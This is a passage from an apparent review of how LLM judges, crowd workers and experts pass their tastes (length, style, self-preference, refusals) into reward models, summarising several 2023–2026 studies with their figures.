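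So a dataset labeled by GPT-3.5 Turbo and one labeled by a 2026 judge could teach reward models opposite preferences about length. Reward models have changed in the same direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer to grade-school math problems. When the correct answers, which averaged 171 words, were replaced with verbose versions averaging 477, the accuracy of OpenAssistant's 2023 reward model, built on the small language model DeBERTa, rose from 49.5% to 83.7%. A newer Skywork model fell from 84.9% to 71.0%, and one from the Allen Institute for AI fell from 81.2% to 56.2%.

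The developers of these reward models had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. The resemblance therefore isn't evidence that the reward models inherited the judges' new dislike of padding.

### Judges beside people on ordinary pairs

Testing a judge on rewritten answers shows what can sway it, but not how much each preference matters on ordinary pairs. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each one matters for answers to scientific questions. The study used 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where 102 researchers had chosen between two answers with citations. Four LLM judges then labeled the same pairs, with the answers shown in both orders.

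A separate regression for each annotation source predicted the choice between two answers from differences between them, including the number of citations, the diversity of the cited sources, length, and how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. The regression also controlled for which model wrote each answer, so a general preference for one model's answers is less likely to be mistaken for a preference about citations.

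| Change in the chance of winning, in percentage points | People | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More diverse sources | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | no clear effect | no clear effect | −12.8 |

(Each number is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference between the answers.) All four judges valued diverse sources more than people did, but they disagreed about the number of citations. A reward model fitted to Skywork-Critic's labels would probably learn a strong penalty for citations that one fitted to Gemma's labels would not, even if both were trained on the same answers.

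Unlike the human annotators, the judges could not open the cited papers. In a further experiment, Hou and colleagues falsified the reference list of one answer in each pair. All four judges lowered their preference for answers with false publication years, but they reacted more to wrong years in the past than to years in the future, which are plainly impossible. They seem to have responded to something about the references other than whether they could be genuine.

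These preferences also depend on the dataset. On SciArena, people had no clear preference about length, while Gemma and Qwen strongly favored longer answers. On 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions, people favored longer answers by 21.4 points per standard deviation, about twice as much as any of the judges did. All 169 pairs compared the same two models, so the apparent preference for length may partly be a preference for one model's answers. Still, LLM judges evidently don't always favor length more than people do, and a correction measured on one dataset could be wrong for another.

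Adding an instruction meant to counter the length bias had little effect on the judges. Each gave the same verdict as before on at least 97% of the pairs.

### Self-preference

A judge that often picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the rating that each of ten judges gave its own answers with the average rating those answers got from the other judges. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the others did, and GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher. These gaps measure bias only to the extent that the other judges are right about quality. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' consensus also reflects any taste that most of them share.

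Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant instead. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. They then had each of the twenty models compare its own answers with equally good ones from other models, showing each pair in both orders, and counted how often it chose its own answer both times.

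That rate also depends on how consistent the judge is. A judge that always picks the first answer would never choose its own in both orders. The researchers therefore had each judge compare equally good answers from two other models, designated one model as the target, and counted how often the judge chose the target's answer in both orders. A perfectly consistent judge without favorites would do so half the time. Self-preference is the first rate minus the second.

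Of twenty LLM judges, eight significantly favored their own answers and nine significantly disfavored them, so a developer can't assume which direction a judge's bias will take. LongCat-Flash-Chat was at one extreme, choosing its own answers in 74.1% of comparisons against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other, choosing its own answers in 19.3% of comparisons against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of −0.229.

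The definition of "equally good" comes from two LLM judges, whose scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66. It has some support from three human experts, who agreed with the automatic method about whether two answers were equal in quality on 79.8% of pairs chosen to be close to the threshold.

The subtraction has a weakness too. It doesn't seem to remove general tastes in style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Suppose a judge likes long answers and also writes them. When it compares its own answer with another model's, it often picks its own because that one is usually longer. When it compares two other models' answers, the target is longer only about half the time, so the same taste doesn't raise the baseline. A taste for length would then show up as self-preference in the difference between the two rates.

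Whether the judge favored its own writing as such or only features that its writing happens to have, the reward model would learn to reward those features in anyone's answers, including those of a policy that learned to write like the judge.

### Preference leakage

LLM judges favor models that were fine-tuned on their answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers, and did the same with the larger Qwen2.5 14B. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the fine-tuned models against each other on the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

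The preference leakage score measures how much a student model gains when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its student in 60% of the comparisons with Gemini's student, while Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in only 40%. The average win rate is 50%, and GPT-4o's 60% is 20% higher than that. The score is the mean of this excess for the two students.

With Mistral students, the bias score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with Qwen students. So a judge that taught a student does not always show a bias toward it that this score can detect. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama write so similarly, or have such similar preferences, that neither favors its own student over the other's.

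For GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data. The score fell from 23.6% for the same model to 8.9% for a different model in the same series and 2.8% for an older series from the same company.

The judges' bias toward their own students doesn't seem to depend on recognizing them. When asked directly, the judges identified their own students' answers about as often as random guessing would. But a small BERT classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the teachers had left traces in the text. In a rerun with a newer Gemini judge, another model rewrote the students' answers to neutralize their style but keep their content. The bias score for GPT and Gemini then fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that about half of the bias came from style.

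These scores compare one judge with another, so they don't show which is right. A separate test with human labels comes closer to showing that. In each pair, one answer came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. When people had preferred the other answer, GPT-4 chose the related model's answer 17.8 points more often than it rejected that model's answer when people had preferred it.

Li and colleagues tested the judges, not reward models, so they did not measure whether a reward model trained on such a judge's labels also learns to prefer the style of models related to the judge.

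### Do reward models favor particular writers?

Fein and colleagues looked for such a preference directly. They took 4,800 answers, written by 24 language models to 2,400 real user prompts, and scored them with five reward models. To measure how much an answer resembles the writing of a given model m, they calculated how probable the answer is under m, as a log-probability per byte of text. Plain, predictable text is probable under every model, so they subtracted the median of the same quantity over nine other models:

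style match with m = log-probability under m − median log-probability under the other models.

They then calculated the rank correlation between this style match and the reward, for each of the ten language models.

| Reward model | Average size of the ten correlations | Most positive | Most negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 0.08 | 0.27 (Qwen2.5 7B) | −0.12 (Gemma 2 9B) |
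| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.11 | 0.25 (Qwen2.5 7B) | −0.21 (Llama 2 7B) |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.09 | 0.24 (Qwen2.5 7B) | −0.12 (Llama 2 7B) |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 (Qwen2.5 7B) | −0.20 (Qwen2.5 0.5B) |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 (Qwen2.5 7B) | −0.23 (Gemma 2 9B) |

The average correlations are small, between 0.08 and 0.12, but for individual language models they reach 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value. By squaring the correlations, Fein and colleagues estimate that style match accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4 to 16% in the strongest cases.

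The correlations concern who wrote the answers, so they don't identify the annotator. A reward model might favor Qwen's style because a Qwen judge labeled its data, or because human annotators happened to like that style. The researchers also did not hold quality constant, so the reward model might favor those answers because they are better.

Learned familiarity with a writer probably doesn't explain all of this. OpenAssistant released the DeBERTa reward model in 2023, and Qwen2.5 appeared in 2024, so DeBERTa's training data can't have contained Qwen2.5's answers. Yet DeBERTa, like the other four, had its strongest positive correlation with Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen2.5's answers must share something with the texts that DeBERTa's annotators preferred, whether good quality or a common chatbot style.

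The style correlations may also partly reflect arbitrary differences between prompts, because they pool answers to different prompts, while the training loss fixes scores only relative to other answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues raise the same concern about length. On one set of answers, the absolute correlation between reward and length averaged 0.32 when they pooled the prompts, but only 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. They did not publish the corresponding figure for style.

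### Swapping the judge

A direct test would have two judges label the same pairs and train a reward model on each set of labels. The closest early experiment is *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023), which trained reward models on labels from crowd workers, from a varied group of simulated annotators, and from GPT-4 with a single prompt. With the first two sources, optimizing the policy too hard eventually led the annotators to judge its answers as worse, but this didn't happen with the single GPT-4 prompt. A consistent judge's preferences are apparently easier to learn and satisfy, but the result doesn't show which of those preferences the reward model learned.

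The Tülu 3 paper (2024) compared several LLM judges as sources of preference labels. Policies trained with DPO on different judges' labels had similar average benchmark scores. This comparison was useful for choosing a judge, but two policies can do equally well on a math benchmark and still differ in how long or how flattering their answers are.

One experiment in *Preference Leakage* comes closer to answering this question. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on answers written by people. They then sampled two answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, had GPT-4o and Gemini each pick the better one, and trained one copy of the model with DPO on each judge's choices. The judges wrote none of the training answers this time, so their preferences could affect the trained models only through the labels. The preference leakage score was 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval, an average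 of 5.2%.

If two students are otherwise equal, a score of 5.2% means that a judge gives its own student a win rate of about 52.6%, while the other judge gives that student about 47.4%. When the judges had written the training answers, these figures were about 62% and 38%. So at least in this case, a judge influenced its student much less by choosing between answers than by writing them. But the experiment covers only one pair of judges and one student model, and DPO trains no separate reward model to inspect. Some of the judge's influence may also have been lost between the labels and the policy's answers, as apparently happened with Markdown in the MultiPref experiments.

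*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a setup in which one "gold-standard judge" labels the training data for smaller judges and then evaluates them by how well they agree with it. Using the same judge for both steps removes differences between annotation sources from the experiment, but it also means that a smaller judge scores better if it copies the gold-standard judge's quirks.

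The evidence that a reward model inherits a particular judge's quirks is mostly indirect, because none of these studies trains separate reward models on two judges' labels for the same pairs and then compares the models' preferences with the judges'. Judges have measurable quirks, reward models have similar ones, and minimizing the training loss pushes a reward model toward whatever the labels consistently favor.

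The missing experiment would also give a simple measure of how much it copies:

share inherited = (taste of reward model 1 − taste of reward model 2) / (taste of judge 1 − taste of judge 2).

Suppose one judge adds 0.6 to an answer's score for every 100 words and another adds 0.2. If the reward models trained on their labels add 0.5 and 0.3, half of the difference between the judges has carried over to the reward models. Both reward models would have to start from the same base model so that any length bias they inherit from it cancels out. Researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, since two runs on the same labels can differ. UltraFeedback already has GPT-4's ratings, so the experiment would mainly require adding a second judge's ratings of the same answers.

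## Do crowds and experts leave different marks?

Half of that experiment has been done with human annotators. In MultiPref, crowd workers, experts and an LLM judge all labeled the same answers, so researchers can compare their preferences directly. Most of the evidence about human annotators comes from pools that each labeled their own dataset, with its own prompts, answers and instructions. A difference between two datasets could come from any of these rather than from the annotators.

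### Who labeled the main datasets

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how builders of human datasets have become stricter about whom they hire. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a 2022 dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, relied on crowd workers with limited quality controls. Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for coding questions, and fluency in the language for questions not in English.

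| Dataset | Who chose | What they chose between |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | Answers in English from a few relatively weak models |
| PRISM | Participants with detailed personal profiles, including census-representative samples for the US and the UK | Answers from 21 models, in 8,011 conversations, many about values or controversies |
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Visitors to a public website | Answers from two anonymous models to the visitor's own prompt |
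| MultiPref | Two crowd workers, two experts and GPT-4 Turbo for each pair | Answers to prompts from older collections, including LMArena and HH-RLHF |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 contracted annotators from 77 countries and regions | 40,476 pairs of answers from 17 models |

Instructions can also create a preference. In its guidelines, Nvidia told annotators of code to check whether it had enough comments and followed an established style, and told multilingual annotators to penalize answers in the wrong language. A reward model that learns from these labels to favor heavily commented code has learned the guidelines. For Nvidia that preference is part of the task, but a developer who wants terse code would call it a quirk. PRISM's participants were instead told to start conversations about values.

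### Finding out what annotators reward

Most studies of annotators' tastes start from a list of possible tastes, such as a preference for length or flattery, so they can't find one that nobody thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a three-step method that finds candidate tastes in the data.

The researchers first look for ways in which paired answers differ. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content and style, and the researchers subtract one answer's list from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small neural network learns to reconstruct its input from a few active features. It has 32 features, of which four are active for an average pair. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of it. For example, a feature that tracks emojis would be positive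 when answer A has more of them, negative when B does, and zero when neither does.

The features are initially just unlabeled numbers, so the second step is to describe them. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then uses the description to decide which answer in each of 300 other pairs has more of the feature. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if these decisions correlate significantly with the feature's actual values.

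Only the third step uses the annotators' choices. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the chance of winning while holding length constant:

P(A preferred) = σ( α + β × feature + γ × difference in length ).

The researchers report the result as a change in win rate. For example, an effect of −31 points for refusals means that answer A's predicted win rate is 31 points lower when only A refuses than when only B does. If the two answers are otherwise interchangeable, the one that refuses wins about 34% of the time.

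The regression can't show that annotators chose an answer because of a feature. But as Movva and colleagues point out, a reward model can learn a feature that only correlates with winning. There is also some evidence that the features match annotators' stated reasons. In a dataset where annotators explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones.

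To measure how much of a reward model's knowledge these features cover, Movva and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on each dataset and compared how well it and the features predicted held-out choices. They used a score (AUC) that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, with 93% on LMArena, 77% on PRISM and only 30% on HH-RLHF. So a small set of describable features explains most of what a reward model can learn from LMArena's voters, at least on these prompts, but only a minority of what it learns from HH-RLHF's crowd workers. What they miss in HH-RLHF could be quality, or tastes too subtle for 32 features to capture.

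### Seven datasets, several tastes

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with an objectively correct answer, such as math and coding problems. Taste matters most in the remaining questions, so the effects are probably larger than they would be over all prompts.

| Dataset | Selected effects on win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Neutral, non-profane tone +14; uncertainty or deflection −14; going along with violent or illegal requests −14 |
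| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone +9; asserting definitive opinions −8; declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic −14 |
| LMArena | Markdown formatting +19; avoiding sexual or intimate roleplay −14; refusing −31 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance +10; informal language or slang +7 |
| Community Alignment | Concrete suggestions +36; prose instead of lists −48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfilling a harmful request instead of refusing −34 |
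| Tülu 3 mixture | Coherent, structured answers +27; fulfilling a request that violates content guidelines +10 |

The autoencoder finds different features in each dataset, so these numbers aren't directly comparable. To compare the datasets, Movva and colleagues chose twelve fairly general features and had a language model mark which answer showed more of each in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. Preferences in Reddit and LMArena were often the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly favored an informal tone, the feature PRISM's participants disliked most.

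This difference may reflect more than the kind of people judging, because the Reddit data differs in other ways too. Its answers are comments by forum users, and its annotators are readers who upvote them. One comment counted as preferred over another if it had at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the other. A joke from a stranger on a forum also differs from a joke from a chatbot that someone asked for help. The effect is small as well, since in Reddit's feature list a joke in place of detailed guidance raised the win rate by only 3 points.

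Even a large effect can be misleading about annotators' views. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. The answers probably lost points because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, such as a request for elegant outfits for a formal event. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalize sustainability everywhere, including in answers to questions about it.

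LMArena voters' dislike of refusals is harder to explain away. They write their own prompts, and someone who asks for sexual or gruesome fiction presumably wants it. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and found that voters overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied, however toxic it was. Voters seem mostly to dislike being refused, since a separate feature for explicit content in place of a refusal changed the win rate by just 1 point. But they also marked down answers that avoided sexual roleplay, even when the researchers left out all pairs with an explicit refusal.

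### Changing a thousand labels

Movva and colleagues tested whether a reward model learns such a taste from LMArena's voters, using two releases that held about 240,000 votes before filtering. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer refused and the other typically contained unsafe content. They reversed up to 1,000 of these labels so that the refusal counted as the winner, then trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B, a small base model, with and without the reversals.

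RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model gives the best answer the highest score. On its safety questions, where guessing is right 25% of the time, the reward model trained on the original votes was right 8.9% of the time. Training with 1,000 labels reversed raised accuracy to 46.2%. Accuracy on everything else, including math and following instructions, changed by less than the margin of error.

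This is more direct evidence than the resemblance between LLM judges and reward models. The prompts, answers and base model were the same in both conditions, so the labels must have caused the change. The starting score is as informative as the gain, because a score far below chance means the reward model had learned to score the unsafe answer higher, rather than just failing to learn about safety. It did so even on questions that LMArena's voters never saw.

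Reversing the labels simulates hypothetical voters who approve of refusals in the clearest cases and otherwise vote as LMArena's visitors do. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a reward model would have learned from another group, such as HH-RLHF's crowd workers, judging the same answers. Whether the voters' dislike of refusals was a quirk also depends on what the developer is building. Someone making a tool for horror writers might regard some of the reversed labels as errors.

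LMArena's public leaderboard ranks chatbots using the same votes. When the researchers recalculated the ratings with the reversed labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

### How often a trait differs and how often it wins

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared three human datasets, MultiPref, LMArena and PRISM, on a fixed list of 40 traits and found that their annotators mostly rewarded the same traits to a similar degree. Much of the apparent disagreement with Movva and colleagues comes from how the two studies count.

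For each pair of answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash decided which one showed more of a trait, or that the trait didn't separate them. The share of pairs that a trait does separate is its relevance. Among those pairs, Cohen's kappa measures how far people's choices follow the trait. Here it equals twice the share of pairs won by the answer with more of the trait, minus one, so it is 1 if that answer always wins, 0 if it wins half the time, and −1 if it always loses. The main measure multiplies the two:

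strength = kappa × relevance.

The table below gives, for each trait and dataset, the share of pairs that differ in the trait, the share of those pairs that the answer with more of it won, and the strength. (The win shares follow from the published kappas.)

| Trait | MultiPref | LMArena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 96%, won 68%, 0.34 | 96%, won 58%, 0.16 | 94%, won 64%, 0.26 |
| More bold and italics | 31%, won 77%, 0.17 | 60%, won 57%, 0.08 | 2%, won 68%, 0.01 |
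| More polite | 34%, won 71%, 0.14 | 42%, won 51%, 0.01 | 58%, won 63%, 0.15 |
| Refuses to answer | 5%, won 59%, 0.01 | 7%, won 13%, −0.05 | 16%, won 34%, −0.05 |
| More offensive | 1%, won 15%, −0.01 | 1%, won 87%, 0.01 | 2%, won 29%, −0.01 |

PRISM's participants chose the answer with more bold text 68% of the time, compared with 57% for LMArena's voters. But almost no PRISM pair differed in bold text, so going by strength alone, PRISM's participants seem indifferent to it and LMArena's voters seem to like it.

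Relevance depends on the answers alone. If PRISM's organizers had replaced every participant and kept the texts, the share of pairs that differ in bold text would still be 2%. That share depends mainly on the prompts, since few models put an opinion about religion under bold headings, and partly on which models wrote the answers. Movva and colleagues found the same thing when they compared PRISM with Community Alignment. Annotators in both had the same instruction, but PRISM's answers came from 21 different models, while Community Alignment's came from a single model told to vary the values in them. PRISM's pairs differ more in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differ more in content.

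Politeness, by contrast, separates 42% of LMArena's pairs, more than in MultiPref, so voters had plenty of opportunities to reward it, but they didn't. Findeis and colleagues also note that LMArena's voters, unlike the other two groups, didn't on balance reward ethical considerations or less harmful content. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from LMArena, so differences in prompts probably don't explain the whole gap in politeness. But Findeis and colleagues don't hold length constant, as Movva and colleagues do. If polite answers tend to be longer, the apparent preference for politeness among MultiPref's annotators may partly be a preference for length.

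Two datasets can have the same strength for a feature but different win rates. For refusals, LMArena and PRISM both have a strength of −0.05, but a refusal won 13% of the time on LMArena and 34% on PRISM. In MultiPref, refusals won more often than they lost. The largest reversal is for offensive answers, which LMArena's voters usually chose and annotators in the other datasets usually rejected. Only 70 of 10,000 LMArena pairs differed in offensiveness, so the LMArena estimate is rough, but its direction agrees with what Movva and colleagues found using a different method.

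The pools mostly agree about common traits and disagree about some rare ones. Strength is a reasonable measure of how much a trait helps predict labels across a whole dataset, but a poor guide to what a reward model will do when a rare trait comes up. A trait that separates 7% of pairs has little effect on overall accuracy, yet those pairs may be almost all the evidence a reward model gets about refusals. That would explain why the 1,000 reversed labels had a large effect on safety and hardly any elsewhere.

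Kappa also depends on what people are rating, not just on who they are. Refusing to write an erotic story and refusing to discuss abortion both count as refusals, but the same person might welcome one and resent the other.

The measurements also depend on Gemini's labels for each trait. Two of the researchers checked ten traits by hand on 101 pairs. When both they and Gemini marked a trait as applicable, they agreed on which answer had more of it 95% of the time for length, but only 64% for factual correctness. The study's finding that all three pools reward correctness therefore warrants more caution than its findings about length.

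### The same answers, judged by crowd, experts and GPT-4

MultiPref avoids the problem of different texts because experts and crowd workers labelled the same ones. Findeis and colleagues split each group's labels into two sets, each with one label per pair, to check how much the results varied by chance. Strengths never differed by more than 0.02 between two sets from the same group.

| Strength of trait | Experts (two sets) | Crowd (two sets) | GPT-4 Turbo |
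|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

These are the five traits, out of 40, on which the groups differ most. The experts' choices follow each trait least, and GPT-4's follow it at least as closely as any other group's. The differences are small compared with what the groups share. The experts chose the longer answer about 66% of the time, the crowd 69% and GPT-4 70%.

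Replacing the crowd with these experts would hardly change what a reward model learns about length. For a pair in which the longer answer wins at exactly these rates, the learned score gap would be about 0.67 with the experts' labels and 0.81 with the crowd's. In the idealized version of RLHF from the first section, with β at 5, a policy that started with equal probabilities for the two answers would end up giving the longer one 97% of the time with the experts' reward model and 98% with the crowd's.

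Findeis and colleagues suggest that experts rely less on simple heuristics than crowd workers do, and people less than GPT-4. But the numbers would look much the same if the experts were just less consistent, because random choices pull every strength toward zero. Inconsistency alone wouldn't explain experts following correctness more closely than the crowd while following length less, but the comparison can't show whether they do. Correctness separates only 14% of MultiPref's pairs in Gemini's judgment, so a difference in strength of 0.06, the largest possible for a trait outside the top five, would correspond to a difference in kappa of about 0.4. Experts could therefore be a good deal better at spotting errors without the comparison revealing it.

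A smaller rerun used 1,000 pairs and a different model to judge the traits. The crowd again followed most of the ten strongest traits more closely than the experts did, but the experts followed three of them more closely.

Similar averages also don't show how often experts and crowd workers agree on a particular pair. An expert and a crowd worker may each pick the longer answer two times out of three, but on different pairs. Their labels would then show the same preference for longer answers but teach a reward model different things about other qualities. Testing this would require training a separate reward model on each group's labels for the same pairs, and Findeis and colleagues studied only the labels.

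### What specialists add

HelpSteer3-Preference set stricter requirements for its annotators, but its specialists and generalists never labeled the same pairs. Science graduates judged science answers, and software engineers judged code. A reward model could therefore fit both groups' labels by learning only how the subjects differ, as with the code and travel prompts in the first section.

The dataset's high agreement is weak evidence that specialists share a standard. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for all pairs, with almost identical values for the general, science and coding parts. But three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is), and the builders kept only the three judgments that agreed most. They then dropped pairs where those three were more than 2 points apart. This procedure removes minority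 preferences as well as careless judgments. If five annotators answered −3, −1, 1, 2 and 2, the builders would keep 1, 2 and 2 and record a clear win for the second answer, although two of the five preferred the first.

One difference between the pools remains after the filtering. In the general, science and coding parts, annotators mostly rated one answer as clearly better, so the labels peak near −2 and 2. In the multilingual part, the labels cluster around zero. Translated supplied the multilingual annotators and Scale AI supplied the rest, and Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer ratings. They also consider that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, because they came from an older collection, ShareGPT. But the coding prompts also came from ShareGPT, and their labels are firm. This makes the collection's age a less likely explanation,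 though simple questions in Korean or French could still produce answers closer in quality than coding problems do.

Most of the difference in how firmly pools of annotators state their preferences disappears in training, but some of it can still affect the reward model indirectly. The builders dropped pairs whose average rating rounded to zero before training, so a pool that hedges more loses more of its pairs and has less influence on the result.

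The best of these reward models, built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, roughly 10 points above earlier reward models. The labels are evidently useful, but the dataset also had newer answers and was over four times the size of its predecessor, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the specialists' expertise.

### Whose opinions do reward models share?

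If a reward model learns its annotators' tastes, its opinions might resemble those of a recognizable group of people. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models from 2023 for such a resemblance, mainly using OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of the US public, with answers broken down into 60 demographic groups.

The reward model scored each answer option as a response to the question. Elle converted the scores into percentages with the softmax function, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options, and compared them with the percentages of each group that chose each option. For questions with N ordered options, the measure was

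alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1),

averaged over all questions. The distance is how many steps along the scale, on average, one would have to move people's answers to turn one distribution into the other.

How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, with a similar measure, alignment with all participants combined ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for one of OpenAssistant's models. But the seven models tended to rank demographic groups by alignment in the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. Some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked near the bottom.

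The agreement is striking because the models learned from different annotation sources. One came from the builders of UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4, while Beaver learned from human labels. If each model had learned its own annotators' preferences, their rankings should have differed more.

This pattern may arise because a reward model that scores all the options about equally aligns better with groups whose answers are evenly split. Suppose a question has four ordered options and the reward model gives each one about 25%. A group that answers 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% then gets an alignment of 0.93, while a group that answers 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% gets 0.65. People at the political extremes plausibly give more lopsided answers than most, which would put them near the bottom for any reward model with nearly equal scores. Comparing each model's ranking of groups with the ranking produced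 by equal scores would show how much of the pattern this explains.

Stereotype tests gave less uniform results. On StereoSet, where a model chooses between a stereotype, its opposite and an irrelevant sentence, UltraFeedback's reward model favored the stereotype for every demographic category, while Beaver showed almost no preference among the three options. Because Beaver chose irrelevant sentences so often, its result suggests a lack of ability more than a lack of prejudice.

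None of this shows that the reward models' opinions come from the annotators. Elle compared the models with the general public, not with the people or judges who labeled their training data. The opinions could equally come from the base models, which a later section discusses.

Another experiment bears on the strong claim that a reward model infers who is choosing and adjusts its scores. Elle put a description of a person in front of each question, such as a statement that the speaker was born female, or an instruction to answer as a member of some group. If a reward model had learned how different groups choose, its scores should have shifted toward the described group's preferences. The descriptions had only small effects, and most of the models matched a group better without them. This fits the weak claim that reward models learn an average taste. But preference datasets seldom state who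 is choosing, so these models had little chance to learn what such a description implies.

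## What does a reward model do with annotators who disagree?

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, no matter who labeled it. When annotators want different things, it still uses the same score for all of them.

Suppose 100 annotators compare answers A and B to the same prompt. In a divided pool, 60 of them always prefer A and 40 always prefer B. In a noisy pool, all 100 slightly prefer A but often miss the difference, so each picks A only 60% of the time. Both pools give A 60% of the votes, so a reward model fitted to either pool learns the same score gap, log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

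The policy then gives both pools the same answers. In the idealized version of RLHF from the first section, with β at 5, a policy that started with equal probabilities ends up giving A 88% of the time. This helps the noisy pool, because everyone gets the better answer more often. In the divided pool, the 40 people who would reject A now get it 88% of the time.

The agreement rate between annotators doesn't separate the pools either, since two random annotators agree about 52% of the time in both. The pools differ only when the same person judges the pair again, because annotators in the divided pool always repeat their choice, while those in the noisy pool repeat it 52% of the time. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines a population's preference as the average of its annotators' individual probabilities, which is 0.6 in both pools.

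Majority voting hides even more of the disagreement. If a developer collects five labels per pair and keeps the majority's choice, A wins 68% of the time and the learned gap grows to 0.77. With hundreds of labels per pair, A would win almost every time.

### Votes don't record strength

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when annotators disagree, a reward model that gives each answer a single score ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of votes it gets against each of the other answers. The result applies to labels affected by hidden context, the paper's term for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons between all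 answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

The rule can produce odd results. For example, if we add a third answer, C, for the divided pool to rank, the 60 annotators might rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40 might rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
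| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

A beats both other answers, but B has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to C. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes puts B about 0.3 above A, although A was 0.41 ahead without C. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers are in the dataset. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses this flaw, but also notes that chatbot answers differ from candidates in a vote because they aren't a fixed list, and the model that writes them changes while developers collect labels.

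Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this rule also gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60 pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.40 and A would win.

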